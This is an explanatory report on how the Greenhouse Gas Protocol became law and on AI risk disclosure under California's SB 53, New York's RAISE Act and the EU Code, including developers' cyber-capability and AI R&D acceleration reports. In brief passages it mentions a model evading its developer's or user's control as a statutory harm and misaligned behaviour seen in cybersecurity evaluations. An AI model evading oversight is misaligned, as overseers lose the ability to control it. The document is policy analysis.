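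Separate statements would clarify what each figure is for, but they wouldn't by themselves make two companies' physical inventories comparable. Gillenwater (2025), in *What is GHG Accounting?*, proposes a more drastic change. He too would separate the inventory from the effects of a company's actions, but he would also give each industry a fixed boundary, wide enough that a company that outsources as much as possible and one that does everything itself would report comparable totals. In parcel delivery, the boundary would include driving no matter who owned the trucks, so DHL could no longer appear to emit less by hiring contractors.

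It would also limit which emissions a company counts. A cotton farmer wouldn't count the gas that households burn to heat water for washing socks, because no cotton farmer would plausibly run that process or have data on it. But each industry would need its own rules, people would argue over every borderline process, and companies could lobby to exclude their worst sources. Gillenwater says that if GHG Protocol doesn't want comparable inventories, it should tell readers so prominently and end what he calls the "comparability illusion".

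The impact statement has a different weakness. Its figures depend on a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened if the company had done nothing. If another investor would have built the solar farm anyway, the factory avoided no emissions, and measurement can't establish whether another investor would have built it.

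## How a voluntary method came to be written into law

Legislators and standard setters have written the Protocol's method into disclosure rules, although its figures are often hard to compare. They did this two decades after companies first needed such a method. In the late 1990s, a firm that wanted to count its emissions had to devise its own way to do it. *Private Standards in the Climate Regime* (Green, 2010) describes how the cement maker Holcim surveyed its businesses and found seven methods in use, which gave widely different results for the same activities.

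BP had the same trouble in 1997, when it announced an internal emissions trading programme but had no uniform way of measuring its emissions. It wrote its own rules within months and used them to calculate inventories for 1990 and three later years. Governments could offer little help, because the IPCC's guidelines covered whole countries and most other early methods covered single projects, such as replanting a forest.

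Companies also expected regulation. In 1997 governments signed the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty unrelated to the GHG Protocol, but nobody knew what the treaty would mean for individual firms. David Moorcroft, who then ran WBCSD's climate and energy work, told Green that business finds it much easier to influence rules early than to undo a proposal regulators have already presented.

### Two drafts become one

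In October 1998, WRI, BP, General Motors and Monsanto published an agenda for business action on climate change and pledged to develop a measurement method together. WRI then learned that WBCSD was planning something similar. According to WRI, its project leader Janet Ranganathan met Moorcroft in a London pub, and they agreed to work together. Industry and environmental groups mostly attacked each other at the time, but they could cooperate on measurement. WRI had the technical expertise, and WBCSD had member companies that might use the result.

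Future users of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol helped draft it. The 2001 edition listed more than 300 contributors from some 200 organizations. Accounting firms reviewed drafts to see whether different people would get the same results, and companies tried out a draft on their own operations. These trials improved the text and gave the companies a reason to keep using the method, since they had already put work into it. Ranganathan recalls that one of the hardest questions was how far along the value chain a company's responsibility extends. The drafting group settled it by creating the three scopes and making Scope 3 voluntary.

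Green gives another reason the participants could agree. Beyond a core of requirements, companies could use the parts of the method they liked and ignore the rest, so participants had little reason to fight over most options. This flexibility attracted users, but it is also much of the reason their figures are hard to compare. The 2004 edition, for example, let BP and Shell each keep the boundary that suited its existing reports. A stricter text might have made inventories more comparable, but with far fewer companies producing them.

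### Questionnaires, registries and a rival

Many companies started using the Protocol through programmes that asked them for emissions data. The EPA became a major funder in 2001 and used the method in its own voluntary programme, which reassured companies that the US government would take it seriously. CDP recommended the Protocol in its questionnaire for investors but did not require it. In 2008, 1,550 companies gave CDP emissions data, and Green reports that more than half of those responding to its survey used the Protocol. She counted about 25 major reporting programmes that had adopted it by 2010.

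After the 2001 edition came out, ISO proposed to write a competing method. Two participants in the talks attributed this to pressure from the oil and gas industry, and a third to institutional defensiveness. WRI and WBCSD negotiated with ISO for about five years and had their business supporters argue that two standards would serve nobody. The standard ISO finally adopted, ISO 14064-1, is almost identical to the Corporate Standard, except that it requires a third party to verify the figures.

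The Protocol had much less success in emissions trading. Of the seven schemes operating when Green wrote, only the voluntary Chicago Climate Exchange used it. The others measured emissions at individual plants or projects, which avoids the double counting that corporate boundaries allow. The method therefore spread first among voluntary programmes, where a questionable figure had few consequences for a company.

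Target-setting schemes such as SBTi later built on the same inventories. By the time legislators wanted company-wide emissions figures, many large firms already had staff and auditors who knew the Protocol and software that supported it. Legislators could refer to the Protocol in law without making these firms start again.

### Green's explanation

Green calls this "private entrepreneurial authority", meaning that private bodies write rules that others choose to follow, without a government delegating the task to them. She explains it in terms of demand and supply.

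Companies gained three things from using the Protocol. They saved money by adopting a ready-made method instead of inventing one. Early users could prepare for regulation and perhaps get ahead of competitors. They could also present themselves as leaders on climate change. In WRI's history, Cynthia Cummis, who worked on the Protocol, puts most weight on this last benefit. She says companies joined voluntary programmes for their reputation, and their peers followed to avoid being left behind.

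Governments did not write the rules for how companies should account for their emissions. The European Union disagreed with a group of countries that included the United States and Japan about how large a role emissions trading should play. Since accounting rules would determine what companies could trade, the dispute kept those rules off the agenda too. The secretariat of the UN climate convention was the obvious body to write them, but it had neither a mandate nor enough staff.

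The explanation fits the events, but it rests largely on interviews with people who built or adopted the Protocol, and it concerns a single success. The UN Environment Programme published its own tool for company emissions in 2000, a year before the Protocol, and few companies used it. A lack of public competition therefore can't fully explain the Protocol's success. One of the tool's creators told Green that it was meant for smaller firms and that the agency never publicized it widely. WRI and WBCSD had spent three years recruiting users before they published anything, which looks like the more important difference.

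### How disclosure rules refer to the Protocol

A legislature can adopt an outside method by citing it instead of copying hundreds of pages into the law. The wording of the citation determines how much freedom companies have.

California's SB 253, enacted in 2023, has the strictest wording. It requires American companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to measure and report emissions "in conformance with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol standards and guidance" (Counsel Stack, *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act*). The statute names the Corporate Standard and the Scope 3 Standard and sets penalties of up to $500,000 a year.

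IFRS S2 requires companies to measure emissions "in accordance with" the 2004 Corporate Standard, unless a public authority or stock exchange requires a different method. The looser European standards of 2023 require companies only to "consider" the Protocol's principles, requirements and guidance, which leaves room for other methods.

These texts also differ in whom they bind. IFRS S2 binds no company until a government or an exchange adopts it. The European standards apply through the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit that directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, so most of the companies it originally covered will no longer have to report under it.

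In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted climate disclosure rules in 2024 but suspended them before they took effect. 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules* reports that the commission proposed abolishing them in June 2026. Chemnick's (2026) *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* reports the managers' objection that companies don't always provide this information unless they are required to. Investor advocates question whether the reversal is legal, and Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* says the commission could end up back in court.

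Such a repeal removes a duty to publish but does not change the method. A company that the European directive no longer covers can still use the Protocol to calculate its emissions for CDP, a customer or a bank.

### California's first reporting year

On 27 July 2026, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state agency that enforces SB 253, released changes that moved the first reporting deadline from 10 August to 10 November. The changes also confirmed that companies didn't have to report Scope 3 yet, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). WilmerHale reports that the regulation took effect on 12 October, four weeks before the reports were due.

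Companies could submit an existing report, figures they had already given to another programme, or CARB's own template. A company that was not collecting emissions data by 5 December 2024 could send a letter saying so. CARB invited companies to describe their boundaries, emission factors and assumptions but did not require them to. Readers of the first reports may therefore be unable to tell whether two companies' totals cover the same kinds of operation.

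CARB's proposals for 2027 would close some of these gaps. According to Ropes & Gray's *CARB Fleshes Out Proposed SB 253 GHG Emissions Reporting and Assurance Requirements* (2026), companies would have to disclose their boundary approach, warming potentials and sources of emission factors, and report Scope 2 by both methods. They would recalculate earlier years if structural and methodological changes together altered the base-year total by more than 5%. Independent checkers would also have to provide limited assurance, which involves less testing than a full audit. The statute requires reasonable assurance, the stricter level, from 2030.

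For Scope 3, CARB proposed to start with the five most commonly reported categories: purchased goods and services, fuel- and energy-related activities, waste, business travel and commuting. These are not necessarily the largest, and they exclude the use of sold products, so an oil company could leave out most of its emissions.

### What the appeals court accepted

On 9 November 2026, the day before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court cast doubt on whether California can require Scope 3 figures. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had argued that SB 253 and a companion law, SB 261, violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. SB 261 would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publicly disclose their climate-related financial risks. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes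 how a divided panel treated the three kinds of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Type of speech | Legal test | Preliminary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and Scope 2 | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Likely constitutional |
| Scope 3 | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| Climate risk reports (SB 261) | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must directly advance a substantial state interest. Under strict scrutiny, it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. The court applied intermediate scrutiny to Scopes 1 and 2 because they are factual information about a company's own operations and matter to investors. It also credited studies that found emissions cuts of about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. Those percentages match the studies of British companies and American plants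 discussed earlier, which measured direct emissions and so give little support to the Scope 2 requirement.

The Scope 3 requirement failed in court partly because of how companies calculate these emissions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, the court reasoned that companies would have to collect data from suppliers or rely on industry averages and proxies. The court considered neither accurate enough to justify mandatory reporting when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. The state had also offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

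When California passed the law, GHG Protocol published a statement calling the Scope 3 requirement critical because these emissions usually make up most of a company's total. The ruling concerns whether a state may force a company to publish an estimate of what others emit, and it does not dispute GHG Protocol's reasoning.

SB 261 fared worst because it requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. By the same reasoning, a rule requiring AI developers to publish the results of tests they had run would be easier to defend than one requiring them to forecast catastrophes.

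The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale considers further appeals likely. A lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. The statute includes a severability clause, which favours keeping the rest. If the lower court finds that the requirements cannot be separated, California could lose the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements as well.

### When a private body revises a text that a law cites

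The effect of the revised Corporate Standard on each disclosure rule will depend on whether the rule refers to a specific edition or to the latest one. If it names a specific edition, companies follow that edition until the rule-maker adopts a newer one. If it refers to the latest edition, companies must follow every new edition, so WRI and WBCSD could change companies' legal duties without a vote in any legislature.

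IFRS S2 and the European standards of 2023 name the 2004 edition of the Corporate Standard, but SB 253 gives no date. Carbon Accountable, a group that submitted comments to CARB, argues that companies must therefore use the newest version. CARB's staff disagreed in July 2026, saying that the law would not update automatically and that CARB would have to act to adopt any new edition. Deloitte's *California Air Resources Board Hosts Second Workshop* notes that the proposals for 2027 refer to the 2004 Corporate Standard and the 2015 Scope 2 Guidance.

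A fixed reference keeps public officials in charge and gives companies time to prepare, but it can leave companies working from two editions at once. Suppose the haulage company from the earlier examples controls the cement plant it half owns and reports by equity share. The 2004 edition allows this, so in California the company would count 20,000 tonnes from the plant. The draft of the next edition abolishes equity share, so a lender that had switched to it would expect 40,000. The dispute over hourly matching could likewise produce two different Scope 2 figures.

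Starting in 2033, California's law also allows CARB to replace the Protocol with another globally recognized standard if it decides that doing so would better serve the law's goals.

### Who controls the revisions

Who writes the Protocol matters more now that companies can face penalties for departing from it. GHG Protocol adopted a formal governance structure in 2024. Technical working groups develop proposals, and an Independent Standards Board decides on them by a two-thirds majority. A Steering Committee then checks whether the board followed the procedure.

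In *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol* (2026), Danny Cullenward, an economist and lawyer at the University of Pennsylvania, criticizes this structure. He is a party to the dispute, since he sits on the standards board and has filed a formal complaint about its conduct. He sorted the members of both bodies by their current affiliations or, where they listed none, their former ones.

| Background | Standards board | Steering Committee |
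|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 5 | 8 |
| Academia and research | 4 | 0 |
| Environmental groups | 0 | 2 |
| Government and standards bodies | 2 | 1 |

Cullenward argues that without environmental groups on the board, its scientists are the only counterweight to business and start to look like another interest group, which undermines the board's own rule that scientific integrity comes first. By his count, business members can't pass a standard alone, because approval takes eight of the 11 votes. Any four members can block a proposal, and the business members and the academics each have at least four votes.

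Outsiders can't see whether either group does so, because the board votes by secret ballot and doesn't attribute votes to members even in its internal meetings. Members also sign non-disclosure agreements. The board's terms of reference require it to publish minutes, but Cullenward found none for any meeting since it began work in September 2024. He does credit GHG Protocol with documenting most of the working groups' activities in detail.

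Cullenward and a colleague filed a complaint in January 2026 about the handling of rules for forest carbon. In late April the chair of the Steering Committee ruled on it, gave the two members a brief written response and forbade them to share it, even with the rest of the board. The chair also decided that GHG Protocol would publish neither the complaint nor the response, so readers cannot judge whether the complaint had merit. They can check Cullenward's points about membership and missing minutes against public documents. GHG Protocol has since published a summary of the board's July meeting that includes the result of a poll.

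The partnership with ISO, announced in September 2025, could make the process harder to follow. It should spare companies from reconciling two sets of standards, and it gives the Protocol the backing of a network of national standards bodies. But some of the drafting will move to joint working groups, whose rules don't require them to publish their membership and have weaker requirements for balancing interests. For the joint group on product emissions, Cullenward found 23 members listed on GHG Protocol's website, apparently the ones its own board had nominated, but no record of anyone appointed through ISO.

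## What AI disclosure rules require and what developers report

California's climate law requires companies to calculate their emissions using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, but SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI models, doesn't specify a method for calculating risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, includes the legislature's finding that the state needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" from frontier developers. However, the operative sections let each developer define its own thresholds and choose its own tests.

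### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. Later fine-tuning and other major modifications count towards the total, so a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original training run and 3 × 10^25 in later rounds reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and falls under the law. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

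These large developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they apply. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can satisfy this requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They report confidentially to a state office, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models internally.

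The statute defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control.

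These numbers describe severity. The statute sets no number for probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". If two developers each estimated a 0.1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, an expected loss of $1 million a year, one could call the risk material and the other immaterial, and neither would have to publish its estimate.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

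New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's figures for compute, revenue, deaths and damage. Like California's law, it lets developers set their own thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law most in enforcement. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires them to register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November and that the attorney general was setting up a team to enforce the law.

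New York can fine large developers that break their own frameworks up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers with strict, precise thresholds therefore face more legal risk than those with vague thresholds. However, the new office may add reporting requirements, so it could ask for more detail without a new statute.

Illinois has enacted a third law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The law's definitions are nearly identical to those of the other two, but it also requires independent audits of large developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but without a shared method, the auditor has no outside rule for judging whether the developer calculated its risk correctly.

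In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would each create a federal regulator and government evaluations, but none is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply that gives signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

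The compute threshold determines who must report, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them no longer at the frontier.

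The Code goes further than the American laws by explicitly calling for an estimate of each systemic risk's probability and severity. But developers can use almost any format, such as "moderate", "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. Suppose a developer believes there is a 1% to 2% yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs €10 billion. It could report those numbers, which imply an expected loss of €100 million to €200 million a year, or it could write "moderate", which a competitor might also use for a risk ten times smaller.

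Developers also define their own risk tiers. These must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The developer then adds a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The Code requires an appropriate margin but doesn't specify its size.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
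|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | None, but smaller firms may report in less detail |
| Harm named in the definition of the risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as California | No figure |
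| Who sets the capability thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Form of the risk estimate | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Words, numbers or both |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The Code is stricter about the evidence behind the estimate. Developers must give the EU's AI Office all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, and explain how they ran and scored each test and how they elicited the model's abilities. They must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official with two such reports could work out why their scores differ. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

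### Three reports on hacking ability

Developers' reports on cyberattacks show how much these rules leave unspecified. The three reports compared here show what kind of claim each company makes. They don't show whose current model is most dangerous, because they cover models of different ages and OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes their cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company has released. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro each compare the model with a threshold in the company's own safety policy. Anthropic's 2025 policy had formal thresholds for biological weapons and for AI research but none for cyberattacks.

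| | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | Google: Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, among others | Hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications, simulated networks | Google's own hacking challenges |
| Standard of comparison | Anthropic's earlier models | OpenAI's "High" threshold | Google's first threshold for cyber misuse |
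| Meaning of the threshold | No formal threshold in the 2025 policy | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | The model gives enough help with major attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Result | Better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the reported tests | Treated as "High" because OpenAI couldn't rule it out | Early-warning level reached, threshold not reached |

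A reader can rank Anthropic's models with some confidence, because the company ran the same tests on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. But these results are not enough to rank the three companies' models against each other. OpenAI's model may count as "High" while Google's stays below its threshold because OpenAI's is better at hacking. Or OpenAI may have a lower threshold, or may act on suspicion where Google would wait for evidence.

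Even a complete ranking of models by capability wouldn't rank them by risk, because risk also depends on safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers, which are filters meant to catch dangerous requests. A test of the underlying model gives one result for both products, though a criminal would presumably get less help from Fable. An insurer would therefore also need to know how often the classifiers fail.

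Anthropic also summarizes some risks in words. In 2026 it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", saying that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Its system card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, rates the same kind of risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. These statements give the direction of change but not its size. The Code accepts qualitative scores like these.

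Biological risk poses a further problem because the result depends on what a person could do without the model. Anthropic judges that Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop biological weapons, and it is less certain about how much the model would speed up experts. OpenAI's April 2025 policy compares the help a novice gets with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. SB 53 excludes information that the public can already find in much the same form outside AI models. A model that repeats the explanations current chatbots give adds nothing compared with those chatbots, but it may add a lot compared with the tools of 2021.

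### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Developers also report on whether AI is speeding up AI development, which could leave less time to find and fix dangers. Three accounts from autumn 2026 measure different things, which is why they seem to conflict.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

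Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if the company either observes or expects a certain speed-up in progress. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, and its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

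| Who made the assessment | What they assessed | Standard of comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks | Its progress from March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice as fast |
| Anthropic | Observed and expected acceleration | The threshold in its own policy | Met, because of expected acceleration |
| Google DeepMind | Growth of its internal capability index | The index's earlier trend | No significant speed-up |

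METR and Google DeepMind could both be right, since they studied different companies. But the choice of scale could also produce different answers for a single company. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and successive models can complete tasks that take a skilled person one, two, four and eight hours. Measured in hours, each gain is larger than the one before. On an index that adds a point for each doubling, progress is steady. If the next model can complete 32-hour tasks, the index rises by two points in six months, twice the earlier rate. On a test marked out of 100, where the models already score in the high 90s, the same improvement might barely change the score.

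Finding the cause of an acceleration is harder than measuring the rate of progress. METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model also scored above the company's trend, but the company credited more computing power and organizational investment. To separate these causes, a developer has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI's help. The same difficulty arises in estimating what would have happened if a company hadn't financed a solar farm. In an interview published in late November by The News International, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. That seems to conflict with the company's October account of Argon, though he may have meant later work.

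Relying on expectations makes sense for Anthropic's safety policy, because a developer that waits until it observes a dangerous acceleration may respond too late. But it also makes the claim harder to check, because an auditor can compare measured progress with test records, while an expected acceleration is more like the truck manufacturer's guess about how far its trucks will run.

Anthropic used a simpler argument for Sonnet 5. It concluded that the model didn't cross its threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This reasoning works if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold and the evaluations cover the abilities that matter. It doesn't require an exact estimate of the speed-up, but another developer couldn't easily use it without access to Mythos 5 and the same tests.

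Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable if the evidence describes research methods, but the public then has to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence. A haulier's auditor can at least compare the reported diesel figure with the supplier's invoices.

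### What other large companies disclose

Most companies use AI without training frontier models, and these AI laws don't require them to publish an assessment of AI's risks. The best evidence on what they disclose comes from Saeri and colleagues' study of 200 large listed companies: the world's 100 largest by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company.

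They searched the documents for keywords about AI and its risks and used a language model to code each matching passage. Human reviewers then checked every company's classification on each of the 24 risks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk even by this low standard (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). The share among the top 100 was 32%, so the estimate implies about 65% among the other 900.

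Five risks accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. The surveyed experts considered the concentration of power and a race to deploy AI at the expense of safety among the most severe risks, but almost no company mentioned either. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts judged their sector more vulnerable to it, but not if the experts considered them most responsible for addressing it.

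The researchers invited 173 companies to correct errors or supply missing documents, but only 16 replied. The study's main limitation for comparing AI developers is that it sampled only listed companies, which excluded several developers of the most capable models. Its yes-or-no coding also gives a passing sentence the same credit as a detailed assessment.

Partnership on AI's July 2026 draft would have companies disclose more. It suggests reporting revenue gained or lost through AI, operating costs, capital spending and savings to show risks and opportunities to the business. For effects on other people, it lists the number and quality of jobs, human rights such as privacy, and the environment, alongside system performance, incidents and audits. Companies would also disclose any targets they had set and explain how they track whether their approach works.

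Only the financial items have an established method, because companies already have accounting rules for revenue and costs. The draft gives no formula for the others, so two companies could both report ten AI incidents when one counted every wrong answer that reached a customer and the other counted only cases where someone was injured.

One question in the draft asks what percentage of revenue comes from high-risk AI applications, such as defence, law enforcement, employment decisions and mental health advice. The answer comes close to a usable figure, since companies could calculate it from their accounts if they agreed on the list of uses. It would measure how exposed the business is to high-risk uses, but not how likely an accident is or how much harm it would do.

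The draft calls for comparable and verifiable information and tells companies to consider what would help investors make meaningful comparisons with competitors, but it leaves each company to decide how to do this.

### Why developers use different methods

Developers have practical reasons for reporting capabilities instead of calculating risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, concedes in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that capability thresholds measure risk less directly than thresholds for likelihood or severity. It prefers them because they are easier to measure and because capability is a better proxy for risk than compute. METR found in 2024 that every safety policy it studied used capability thresholds. Even when companies agree to measure capability, each still has to decide which capabilities matter and what level is too high.

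Tests also go out of date. Once models solve nearly every task, a test can't distinguish the best from the good, so developers replace it. Tests can also leak into training data, and a model trained on the answers will appear more capable than it is. The EU Code describes methods for understanding and managing AI risks as an evolving challenge, and it aims to reward developers that find better ones. A law that named a particular hacking test could require companies to keep running it long after it is no longer informative.

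Publishing full details can also be dangerous. Questions that test whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain information useful to someone who wants to make one. Details of elicitation may reveal how to bypass a model's safeguards, and some are trade secrets.

These are good reasons to change tests over time and keep some of their contents confidential, but weaker reasons to withhold the number of attempts a model had at each task, the tools it could use or the hours testers spent on elicitation. Such details would rarely help an attacker, and without them a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a brief test. New York's new office could use its existing powers to ask developers to publish them, even before anyone agrees on which tests to run.

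## Whether AI risk has a unit that could be standardized

The Protocol works as a method because emissions can be measured in tonnes. Researchers and lawmakers have tried or proposed five things that a shared method for AI risk could measure: the computation that goes into a model, its scores on capability tests, the help it gives a novice, the incidents it causes, and the harm it can be expected to cause. Computation is the easiest to measure but the least directly related to harm. Insurers want to know the expected harm, which is the hardest to calculate.

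### Training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a standard language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. The multiplier is six because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13), or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above California's threshold.

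*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the advantages of compute as a metric. There are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and the data centre operator may be able to confirm it. Diesel is easy to count for similar reasons. But the report advises against using compute alone, partly because it predicts risk poorly without information on how widely people use a model.

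*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the power to halt dangerous training runs worldwide, accepts that compute is an indirect proxy. It still prefers compute to evaluations, which can't cover every risk, and proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the compute limits. The panel would have to revise them often. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained with 10^26 operations three years from now would be as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^26 today.

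Developers can also get around the count without waiting for better algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets comparable abilities with much less compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so it adds little to the total even when it greatly changes the model's behaviour.

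The biggest omission is inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. None of the thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) includes it. The paper gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass. A model that reasons at length or makes many attempts might need only 10^24 for the same ability, which would put it below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

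*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining training and inference compute in a weighted sum of their logarithms. With both weights set to 1, a model that uses 10^26 operations for training and 10^15 per answer scores 26 + 15 = 41, and so does a model that uses 10^24 for training and 10^17 per answer. The score reflects both kinds of compute, but somebody has to choose the weights, and users can increase inference compute after the developer has filed its report.

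### Task length as a measure of ability

Most capability evaluations produce a percentage that means nothing outside the test. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at a more natural unit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR estimates how long skilled people take on more than a hundred software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. If the curve crosses 50% at two hours, the model's horizon is two hours, however quickly the model works.

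*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase tenfold in a year.

Ten tonnes of carbon dioxide are ten times one tonne anywhere on the scale, but the hours used to measure AI time horizons are less uniform. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

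The figures are also least certain for the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that many of their human times were guesses. METR (2026) found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut this model's horizon by 40%. It also estimated that correcting errors in the human times might lower frontier models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

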